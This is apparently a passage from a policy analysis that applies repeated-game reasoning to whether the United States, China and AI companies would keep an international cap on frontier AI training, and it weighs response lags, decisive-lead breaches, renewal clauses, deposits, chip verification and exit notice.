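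Theorists disagree even about whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), expecting it raises rates, because a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much automated labour it will control. In the *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) model, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Bond yields suggest that investors take AI seriously, but because of this disagreement an analyst cannot use them to choose a value for q.

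Higher yields matter more directly through r, because when safe bonds pay investors an extra percentage point, a company normally needs to earn about a point more too. In the large-temptation case with a one-year lag, that point uses up an eighth of the available ρ. But if yields have risen because investors expect an AI upheaval, adding the rise to r and the upheaval to q counts the upheaval twice.

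### Why a forecast made without a cap is the wrong input

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but a capability cap is such a slowdown. If both sides keep the cap, the AI in the forecast arrives later. In Plan A, for instance, the agreement holds back superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Anyone who tests whether a cap would hold by using the original forecast to set q has therefore already assumed that it fails.

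The value of q should include the chance that powerful AI arrives even though this party keeps the cap, whether from developers outside the agreement or from an undetected secret programme. Suppose the median arrival time without the cap is three years. Using that median would give a q of 0.23. Suppose also that outsiders alone have a 20-year median, which contributes 0.035 a year, and that a hidden programme has a 2% chance of succeeding each year. The correct q is then 0.055. With this q, the cap passes in the large-temptation case with a one-year lag, but only if all other causes together add less than 0.027.

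Those outside chances probably grow over time, because outsiders need less money and skill to reach and pass the frozen frontier as chips improve and research spreads. A q of 0.055 at signing might be 0.15 ten years later, so the test has to be repeated.

The uncapped forecast still helps predict what happens after the cap breaks down. It is also the right forecast for a party to use if it is convinced its rival will cheat. A short timeline and deep distrust therefore make each other more damaging.

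### A breach that wins the race

Critics of a pause have a more serious argument than impatience, which is that a country could gain a decisive lead by breaking a self-enforcing cap and then have nothing to fear from the punishment that the cap depends on. Its AI could improve itself faster than anyone else's, and at some point its rivals would stop competing and give in. Nuclear deterrence works because everyone would know within minutes if a country used a bomb, and others could retaliate. But a country could secretly cross the critical threshold in AI and be too far ahead to punish by the time anyone noticed.

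*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes a similar case. A country that overfishes gains less each year as the fish run out, which eventually makes cooperation attractive. An AI lead may instead grow, and the losing side has no equivalent of a nuclear second strike.

The folk theorem can hold in a game that is certain to end eventually, as long as the chance of another round is high enough each time a player decides. Some critics mistakenly add that it requires a positive probability that the game continues forever, which a race to superintelligence cannot offer. A game with a 10% chance of ending each year has about a 0.003% chance of lasting a century and zero chance of lasting forever. Yet sufficiently patient players can cooperate in it, because it is just a game with a δ of 0.9.

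A rising chance of ending is a bigger problem. If both sides know that from 2032 the chance will be too high for the cap to hold, 2032 acts as an expiry date and restraint unravels backwards from it.

The critics' stronger point is that a party might choose this ending by breaching an AI cap, and win the prize. If the ending were random, a party would lose its future gains whether it had complied or cheated. An ordinary q cannot represent a chosen ending, because q is the same whatever the parties do.

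To see how much this matters, add one feature to the small-temptation case. The breacher still gets 3.2 a year during a one-year lag. When the lag ends, it has a probability p of holding a decisive lead worth 20 a year permanently, and otherwise it drops to the racing payoff of 1.0 a year. With ρ = 0.20, the cap is worth 2.5/0.20 = 12.5, a permanent race is worth 5 and a permanent lead is worth 100. The side keeps the cap if

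12.5 ≥ 2.90 + 0.819 × [100p + 5(1 − p)]

This holds only if p is at most about 7%. Without the chance of a decisive lead, the same side would easily keep the cap.

Greater patience hardly helps. With ρ = 0.05 the limit on p is 7.7%, and as ρ approaches zero it approaches

p ≤ (C − R)/(D − R) = 1.5/19 = 7.9%

where D is the yearly value of the lead. A patient party cares more about the future benefits of restraint, but it also cares more about permanent victory. The usual promise of the folk theorem, that enough patience makes cooperation possible, therefore fails when a breach has a good enough chance of winning outright.

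### How quickly a breach could succeed

The objection is decisive only if a breacher can win before anyone responds. Suppose it needs M years on average to get from the capped level to a decisive lead, and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The chance that it wins within the response lag is then p = 1 − e^(−L/M). With the same payoffs and ρ = 0.20, the cap holds only if the lag is no longer than this:

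| Average time from the cap to a decisive lead | Longest lag the cap can survive |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 month |
| 5 years | 4.7 months |
| 10 years | 9.1 months |
| 20 years | 16.7 months |

A party with a short timeline will usually also give a low estimate of M. This is the second way short timelines weaken a cap. A cap that postpones everyone's arrival date does not remove this effect, because M depends on how far the capped level is from the danger point.

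Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If a decisive lead is about three years, a breach that goes unanswered for six months would have to produce progress at six times the historical rate to gain one. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was about twice the historical rate. A secret programme run by a superhuman AI researcher might progress much faster, so this reply is stronger now than it will be in a few years.

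Critics also argue that no monitoring can reliably tell a secret programme from legitimate research before the threshold is crossed, since both use the same chips and similar code. Deterrence doesn't require certainty, but with the payoffs above, others have to respond in time in about 93% of cases, compared with 32% in the ordinary small-temptation case. Nobody has shown that inspectors could achieve this for software.

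### When winning is worth less than it seems

A party that breaks the agreement wins the prize only if it can control the AI it builds. *Why AGI is not like climate change* calls this the escape hatch from its own argument, because racing makes it less likely that anyone will solve the control problem in time. Similarly, a firm that races in Fudenberg and Koh's disaster model puts its own future profits at risk.

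This reply is weaker than it appears. Suppose losing control leaves the breacher with nothing from then on. If the chance of that is 25%, the top of Amodei's range for AI destroying humanity, the limit on p rises only from 7% to about 10%. A party certain of winning the race would still breach unless it thought it had at least an 88% chance of losing control. If it considered losing control as bad as victory is good, a 44% chance would be enough to deter it. Few heads of government have expressed fears close to that level.

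A leader who expects the danger to fall over time has another reason to wait, because the same prize will be safer to pursue later. This reason holds only if the leader trusts the rival to wait too.

The lead might also not last. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. If a decisive lead lasted three years before both sides returned to racing, the limit on p would rise to about 16%. Theft has the opposite effect on a trailing country, however, because a breach then takes far fewer resources.

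Some opponents of a pause argue that uncertainty favours racing. Since nobody can know the chance that a rival is cheating, they recommend minimising the worst possible regret, which they think would be having paused while the rival won. That conclusion depends on how bad each outcome is. If racing could cause a catastrophe that restraint would have prevented, and the harm exceeds the difference between winning and losing the race, the same rule favours keeping the pause.

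So the objection rules out only one kind of cap. If the capped level is a year of work from a decisive lead and a response takes six months, no plausible amount of patience will make the parties keep to the cap.

### Why a known end date makes this worse

As a cap's fixed end date approaches, the parties are like a selfish leader about to leave office. If Plan A's restart in 2040 meant a return to racing, a party that cared only about the years before the restart would be ready to breach from about mid-2038, assuming a small temptation and a one-year lag.

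The prospect of a decisive lead adds a second reason to cheat late, because a secret head start becomes useful on the day the cap ends. With ρ = 0.20, a head start worth 10 on that day has a discounted value of 1.4 ten years earlier, 6.7 two years earlier and 8.2 one year earlier. The reward for cheating is therefore greatest in the last months, when the rival no longer has time to respond.

A party can reason this way even if the treaty sets no end date. If a government privately believes that a rogue developer will reach superintelligence in 2031, it will expect the cap to end then, and its rival may not know this.

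### When the parties have different timelines

Suppose two governments could each gain a decisive lead by breaching an agreement, and the response would come six months after a breach. The first thinks a secret programme would need three years on average to win, so a breach has a 15% chance of succeeding before the response. The second thinks it would need 20 years on average, which puts the chance at 2.5%. With the payoffs above, a government is tempted to breach if it puts the chance above about 7.5%, so only the first is tempted.

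If one party believes powerful AI is near and the other does not, each is likely to misjudge the other by assuming that it shares the same forecast. The first thinks any sensible rival would cheat, so it expects the second to do so and may breach the agreement in what it considers self-defence. The second sees no reason for alarm, so it is slow to prepare a response and would see such a breach as unprovoked aggression.

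Ordinary behaviour also becomes hard to interpret. The government with the long timeline might build data centres to serve businesses, and the worried government could mistake them for preparations to race. If it then asks for intrusive inspections, its rival may suspect espionage, or an attempt to freeze a race that the other side is winning.

Expecting powerful AI soon can also make a government more willing to sign an agreement but more tempted to break it. People who expect dangerous AI soon tend to want a cap most, and Lifland and colleagues treat their forecast as a reason to pause or slow down urgently. A government that thinks the danger is decades away sees mainly the immediate drawbacks of a cap and may refuse to sign. If it does sign, though, it may be more likely to comply, because it doesn't think there is much to gain from cheating yet.

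That reliability could disappear quickly. If the calmer government complies only because it thinks the prize is distant, a single striking result could change its mind, as METR's report did for the forecasters in November. If both sides had the same evidence, they could at least see the change coming. Private evidence is more dangerous, because a government that learns from its own laboratories that a decisive lead is close has a strong reason to keep quiet.

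## Choosing terms that short-sighted parties will keep

Treaty drafters can choose how quickly the parties must respond to a breach, how the cap ends and what a party loses by cheating, though they can't make a president more patient or change a company's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. How much those choices matter depends on how far a party is from passing the patience test.

### One government and one company

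Take a government with r = 0.03, h = 0.15, w = 0.5 and q = 0.23, the yearly chance that matches a median forecast of three years until powerful AI. Its effective discount rate is

ρ ≈ 0.03 + 0.15 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.23 = 0.335

or about 0.34, a time horizon of three years. A company with r = 0.15 and the same other values has a ρ of about 0.46. The table uses the earlier illustrative payoffs: C = 2.5, R = 1.0, and T = 3.2 for a small temptation or 20 for a large one.

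| Party | Temptation and response lag | Highest ρ allowed | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Small, 12 months | 1.15 | Keeps the cap | A lag above 3.4 years, or a median forecast under 8 months |
| Government | Large, 12 months | 0.082 | Breaches | A lag under 2.9 months, or T below 6.3 |
| Government | Large, 2 months | 0.49 | Keeps the cap | A median forecast under 1.8 years |
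| Company | Large, 2 months | 0.49 | Barely keeps it | A median forecast under 2.6 years, or five more days of lag |

In the second row, the cap would fail even with a longer forecast. With q at zero, impatience and the risk of losing office still add up to 0.105, which is above the limit.

The company's margin is too small to rely on, since nobody can estimate these inputs to within a few hundredths. Both two-month results also assume that every breach draws a response. The government would breach if it thought the chance of a response was below 97%, and the company would breach if it thought the chance was below 99%.

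A q of 0.23 is pessimistic, though, because a cap that holds delays the AI that the forecast predicts. If q counts only outsiders and hidden programmes, it is the 0.055 estimated earlier, and the government's ρ falls to 0.16. The government would then resist the large temptation with any lag up to about six months.

### Answering a breach faster

Shortening the response lag, L, does more to keep an impatient party in the agreement than changing any other term, because halving L doubles the highest ρ at which the cap holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty with deadlines of hours and days. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's Executive Council calls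 for an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours.

That leaves most of a two-month lag for noticing the breach and deciding how to respond. The decision is the weak point because the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments everything the inspectors collect. Drafters could go further and let inspections proceed unless the whole Council objects.

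The draft also lists possible responses: closer monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities. Agreeing on the list before anyone cheats should save time. In Gan's example, a pause remains supportable until month 18.9 if a government can restart its own programme immediately after discovering a breach. That limit falls to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

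Cold War history supports the emphasis on detection. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere was easy to enforce because each side could see the other's tests and resume its own. Satellites later made it possible to count missiles without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union, but a secret AI training run is harder to detect than a missile or an atmospheric test.

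Special hardware might help. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove to outsiders how the chip has been used and restrict how it can be used later. To catch tampering at the factory, inspectors would take apart or test perhaps one finished device in 1,000. They would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one chip from a rogue batch of 1,000, and a 97% chance if the batch contained about 3,500. Sampling new chips cannot reveal a secret stockpile of ordinary ones, so Aarne and Petrie also propose a registry of chips and data centres, and they expect intelligence agencies to search for violations.

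The real lag under a treaty can be much longer than its official deadlines suggest. Early signs include late explanations, long arguments over access, and a gap between the number of chips sold and the number registered. The parties could also measure the lag directly by timing drills that run from a simulated alarm to a decision in both capitals.

### Renewal instead of a fixed end

A known expiry date lets restraint unravel backwards, while an uncertain end only adds to q. Arms treaties have used both kinds of term.

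| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely in 1995 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States gave notice in 2001 and left in 2002 |
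| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | No member has withdrawn, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | 6 months | It expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with up to five more | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026 |

The biological weapons case shows that few withdrawals are weak evidence of a treaty's success, because a party that can cheat undetected has no need to withdraw.

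*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This sensibly postpones a question nobody can answer yet, but it gives both sides a date on which restraint may stop. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected no renewal could use the remaining time to prepare for a race.

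Rolling renewal avoids a known last date. The parties could extend the cap automatically every year unless one of them objects. Each party then has to judge how likely the next renewal is. With the large temptation and a two-month lag, the government in the example keeps the cap if it thinks each yearly renewal is at least 85% likely, while the company needs to think it is at least 96% likely. Renewal therefore has to be the default, because requiring new signatures or a new vote every year would create too much doubt.

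The draft superintelligence agreement has unlimited duration instead. The version presented at the IASEAI conference in 2026 suggests lifting the restrictions only after years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, and after other safeguards are in place. This condition keeps the end date uncertain at first. But as researchers get close to meeting it, the parties can tell that the end is near, and companies that want to resume the restricted work have a reason to make the evidence look better than it is.

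Aarne and Petrie also consider rules for chips whose updates expire, with baseline rules to fall back on. If the baseline were the cap itself, a failed renewal would leave the chips restricted, and neither side could start a race just by refusing to sign.

A party that builds far more computing capacity than its permitted work needs, or hires a large team for training runs that the cap forbids, has started to treat the renewal date as an end date. Renewal talks that drag on until the last week are a weaker sign of this. The United States and Russia extended New START only days before it would have expired in 2021.

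### Limiting what one breach can gain

A more modest agreement is easier to keep only if it reduces the gain from a breach, T − C, by a larger proportion than the benefit of restraint, C − R. The patience test depends on a ratio, so if a cap is a tenth as ambitious and every gain and loss shrinks to a tenth, θ stays the same and the cap is no easier to keep. In the example, cutting T from 20 to 6 would be enough for the government to keep the cap even with a one-year lag.

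The most direct way to do this is to set the cap far from the point where a breach could win outright. Suppose a successful breach would give the government a permanent lead worth 20 a year, and that it otherwise faces the small temptation. With a one-year lag, the government keeps the cap only if getting from the capped level to such a lead would take at least 15 years of work on average. With a two-month lag, about two years is enough.

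Gan finds a similar pattern for two equally capable countries. If six months of full-speed progress would give either one a decisive lead, a pause cannot be supported even at the start. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the pause remains supportable until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8. These dates depend on an assumed monitoring cost, but they are a good reason to stop early.

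The amount of available hardware matters too. The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and any unmonitored cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. It lets countries keep their existing chips, which could allow one to break out quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might make a breakout take a decade or more, but it would cost much more. A cheaper compromise would be to stop adding chips. In Gan's model, if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the last date at which a pause is supportable moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

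Parties usually build up to a strong cap in stages. The draft's plan starts with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control has often done. Early stages let inspectors practise while mistakes still do little harm, and they show whether a rival keeps small promises. They provide less evidence of whether it will keep a large one, because a party that plans to cheat can comply until the stakes are high enough. The final stage therefore has to pass the patience test on its own.

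Even a well-chosen limit can weaken over time. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, after three years a run just below the limit could produce a model that once needed 27 times as much computing power. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. If permitted models keep improving on tests of dangerous abilities, T is rising and the parties need to lower the limit.

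### Ratification and statute

Putting a cap into domestic law makes it harder for a successor to abandon, which lowers q. If ratification halved the 0.09 a year that changes of party in the White House might add to q, q would fall by about 0.045, slightly more than the company's whole margin in the example. That reduction would be far too small to make compliance worthwhile for the government that faces a large temptation and a one-year lag.

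The evidence that it would save even that much is weak, since ratified alliances were no less likely to end in violation. American presidents have also left ratified arms treaties without asking the Senate. In 2023, Congress passed a law forbidding a president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could pass a similar law for an AI cap, although lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows Congress to restrict withdrawal this way.

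A statute can do more to change companies' incentives, but it doesn't restrain a government that orders a breach itself. The draft agreement requires each government to punish forbidden research and to protect employees who report it, including by cancelling any confidentiality contract that would stop them. Fines and prison make a breach less attractive to executives, and protected employees may shorten the lag before a breach is detected.

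While they wait for ratification, both sides may also rush to finish work that the cap will forbid, so a temporary freeze should apply until the cap takes effect. A cap meant to restrain the United States and China should take effect only after both have ratified it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a treaty that would take effect 60 days after the second country ratifies it, so two countries with no frontier AI could bring it into force.

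The other side should still worry if a treaty passes on a party-line vote, or if the legislature ratifies a cap and then refuses to pay for inspectors.

### Notice before leaving

An exit clause gives a party that wants to leave an alternative to cheating. The notice period determines how much that party gains by leaving openly. If its rival can prepare to race before the notice runs out, the departing party has little or no time to earn T, the payoff for racing unanswered.

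The proposed periods differ widely. Finke suggests four months, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. That is short by treaty standards, since only 28% of the 86 international agreements in one sample had shorter periods. The compute cap treaty would set the period at six months, and the superintelligence agreement would set it at 12.

A longer notice period is not always safer, because once a party gives notice, both sides know when the cap will end and the departing party has little reason to keep complying. After Japan gave notice under the Washington treaty, it stayed formally bound for two years while its designers worked on battleships far above the limit. An AI developer could likewise prepare data, code and buildings for a forbidden training run and start it on the first permitted day. Inspections should therefore become stricter during the notice period, which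 is also when a departing government is most likely to resist them.

The superintelligence agreement deals with this by requiring a departing country to hand over or disable its advanced chips before it leaves. Even then, other members could attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms remove almost all the benefit of leaving, but they may also remove the reason for having an exit. A government that wanted out would probably keep its chips and cheat, or refuse to sign in the first place. Finke argues more generally that countries are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty.

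A party can also use notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tool. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, after talks with the United States. The following year it secured a promise of fuel oil and two reactors. When it left in 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day's notice. An AI treaty should state that a party that suspends its withdrawal must give the full notice period again if it later decides to leave. A party that stops sharing data or begins to list the "extraordinary events" that most exit clauses require may be preparing to leave.

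### Deposits

A deposit is something valuable that a party hands over when it signs and loses if it breaches. It makes a breach more expensive without making anyone more patient. If the party loses a deposit worth K when the rival responds, it keeps the cap as long as

K ≥ [(T − C)(e^(ρL) − 1) − (C − R)]/ρ

The first term in the brackets comes from the gain during the lag and the second from the losses that follow. If the result is negative, the cap needs no deposit. The table applies the formula to the large temptation.

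| Response lag | Deposit needed from the government | Deposit needed from the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 12 months | 16.3 | 18.9 |

The cap is worth 2.5 a year, so the government would have to risk about two years' worth of its benefits with a six-month lag, and more than six years' worth with a one-year lag. Deposits work best alongside fast detection and are a poor substitute for it.

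Companies in one country could deposit money or shares with a trustee, and a court could enforce the contract, but governments have no such court. The freezing of about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022 showed that a country can lose assets it keeps abroad, but it probably also made other governments less willing to leave any there. None of the treaties in the earlier table requires a deposit, so the case for one is theoretical.

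The closest proposal for AI to a deposit is a switch inside each side's chip clusters that would let the other side shut them down permanently. The superintelligence agreement mentions this as an optional addition. The chips would serve as the deposit, and shutting them down would also end the breach. However, a government might use the switch to cripple a rival that had complied. Aarne and Petrie raise a related concern: a country that designs the control processor for its rival's chips could hide a flaw in it. They suggest passing everything through two processors, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. In their example, this might raise security costs from 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

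A money deposit creates a similar problem if it goes to the victim of a breach, because a party could then profit from a false accusation. Destroying the deposit or giving it to a third party would be safer. The deposit no longer deters a party that has started moving assets out of reach or building clusters that have no switch.

### Reviews away from elections

Scheduled reviews give the parties a chance to adjust a cap before one of them breaks it. They also give a leader a convenient moment to leave the agreement, so it is better to hold them when leaders have most of a term ahead and no campaign to run. This timing avoids the months when a leader's concern for the future is lowest, though it does not change the average h.

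The superintelligence agreement calls for a review conference every three years. If it came into force in mid-2027, the third review would fall in mid-2036, a few months before an American presidential election. Reviews every four years from the summer of 2029 would always fall in the first year of a presidential term, when there are no federal elections. They would also avoid Chinese party congress years until 2037.

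Neither cycle is fast enough for technical decisions. Gan's example agreement stops being supportable well before a first review at three years. The draft superintelligence agreement acknowledges that the interval between conferences may need to be shorter, and it lets a technical body revise definitions and thresholds in the meantime. Technical updates every few months and a political review every four years would be a reasonable division.

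No study has measured whether the timing of reviews helps arms agreements last, but domestic calendars do matter in trade talks. Fearon notes that in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. If a party keeps asking to move an AI review closer to an election, it may care more about voters seeing the review than about adjusting the agreement.

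### Why longer horizons can delay agreement

Several of these terms make a cap last longer, which can also make it harder to negotiate. Fearon models two states that must agree on one of two deals before they can cooperate. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, though the delay hurts both, until one gives way. If the deal will last for decades, each state has reason to hold out longer.

The impatience that makes a government likely to breach a cap also makes it quicker to sign one. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one. If the states discount the future by 10% a year, the slowest pattern of bargaining takes a year on average. By the same formula, it takes two years at a rate of 5% and less than four months at the example government's 33.5%.

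American policy in the 1950s fits the argument. In 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. An American government with a lead in AI might reason the same way today. Finke puts that lead at about seven months.

The theory is limited because Fearon assumes only two possible deals, and in some models where states can offer any compromise, they settle at once. Governments also delay for other reasons, such as technical complexity and opposition at home. Still, waiting is unusually risky for an AI cap, because every month of talks may bring the capped level closer to a decisive lead.

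A short first agreement could reduce the delay, because its terms would apply for less time. It might freeze the largest training runs for a year, renewable by default, while negotiations on a permanent cap continue. The terms should also be fairly even. Fearon finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side that gets less has more reason to cheat.

States that think nobody could enforce a deal have no reason to argue over its details, so they may sign something loose for show. Vague drafts and missed deadlines therefore don't always mean that the parties are bargaining hard. Long fights over exact numbers can be a better sign that they think the deal could be enforced.

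### When both sides would rather forgive

After a breach, both sides would do better by restoring the cap than by racing for years. They may therefore renegotiate, and a party that expects this has less reason to fear the consequences of cheating. The example government passed the test with a large temptation and a two-month lag because it expected permanent racing. To be deterred, it has to expect at least 3.3 years of racing before the cap returns, and the company has to expect at least 5.5 years. Two governments frightened of a race seem unlikely to keep one going that long just to punish a breach.

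A punishment works better if the victim has no wish to cut it short. The cheat could return to the cap first and stay there while the victim is allowed to advance. If the victim then earns 3.2 a year and the cheat earns 0.6, as in the small-temptation payoffs, about two and a quarter years of this would deter the government. The superintelligence agreement already allows something similar, since its Council can order a violator to accept tighter restrictions or give up hardware. But the victim's advance is also dangerous, so taking the cheat's chips may be wiser than letting the victim train larger models.

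The party that cheats must also accept this treatment, and it will do so only if the cap is worth returning to and its breach hasn't already given it a lasting lead. The parties should agree on the penalty before anyone cheats, and the cap should resume only after the violator has surrendered any models it trained in secret.

Renegotiation can begin without a breach. Fearon describes governments that threatened trade wars to get better terms from existing agreements, and a party to an AI cap could similarly threaten to leave at every renewal. Automatic renewal weakens this threat, because the party making the threat has to take the first step towards ending the cap. If one side wins a concession each time it threatens to leave, the other should expect its demands to grow.
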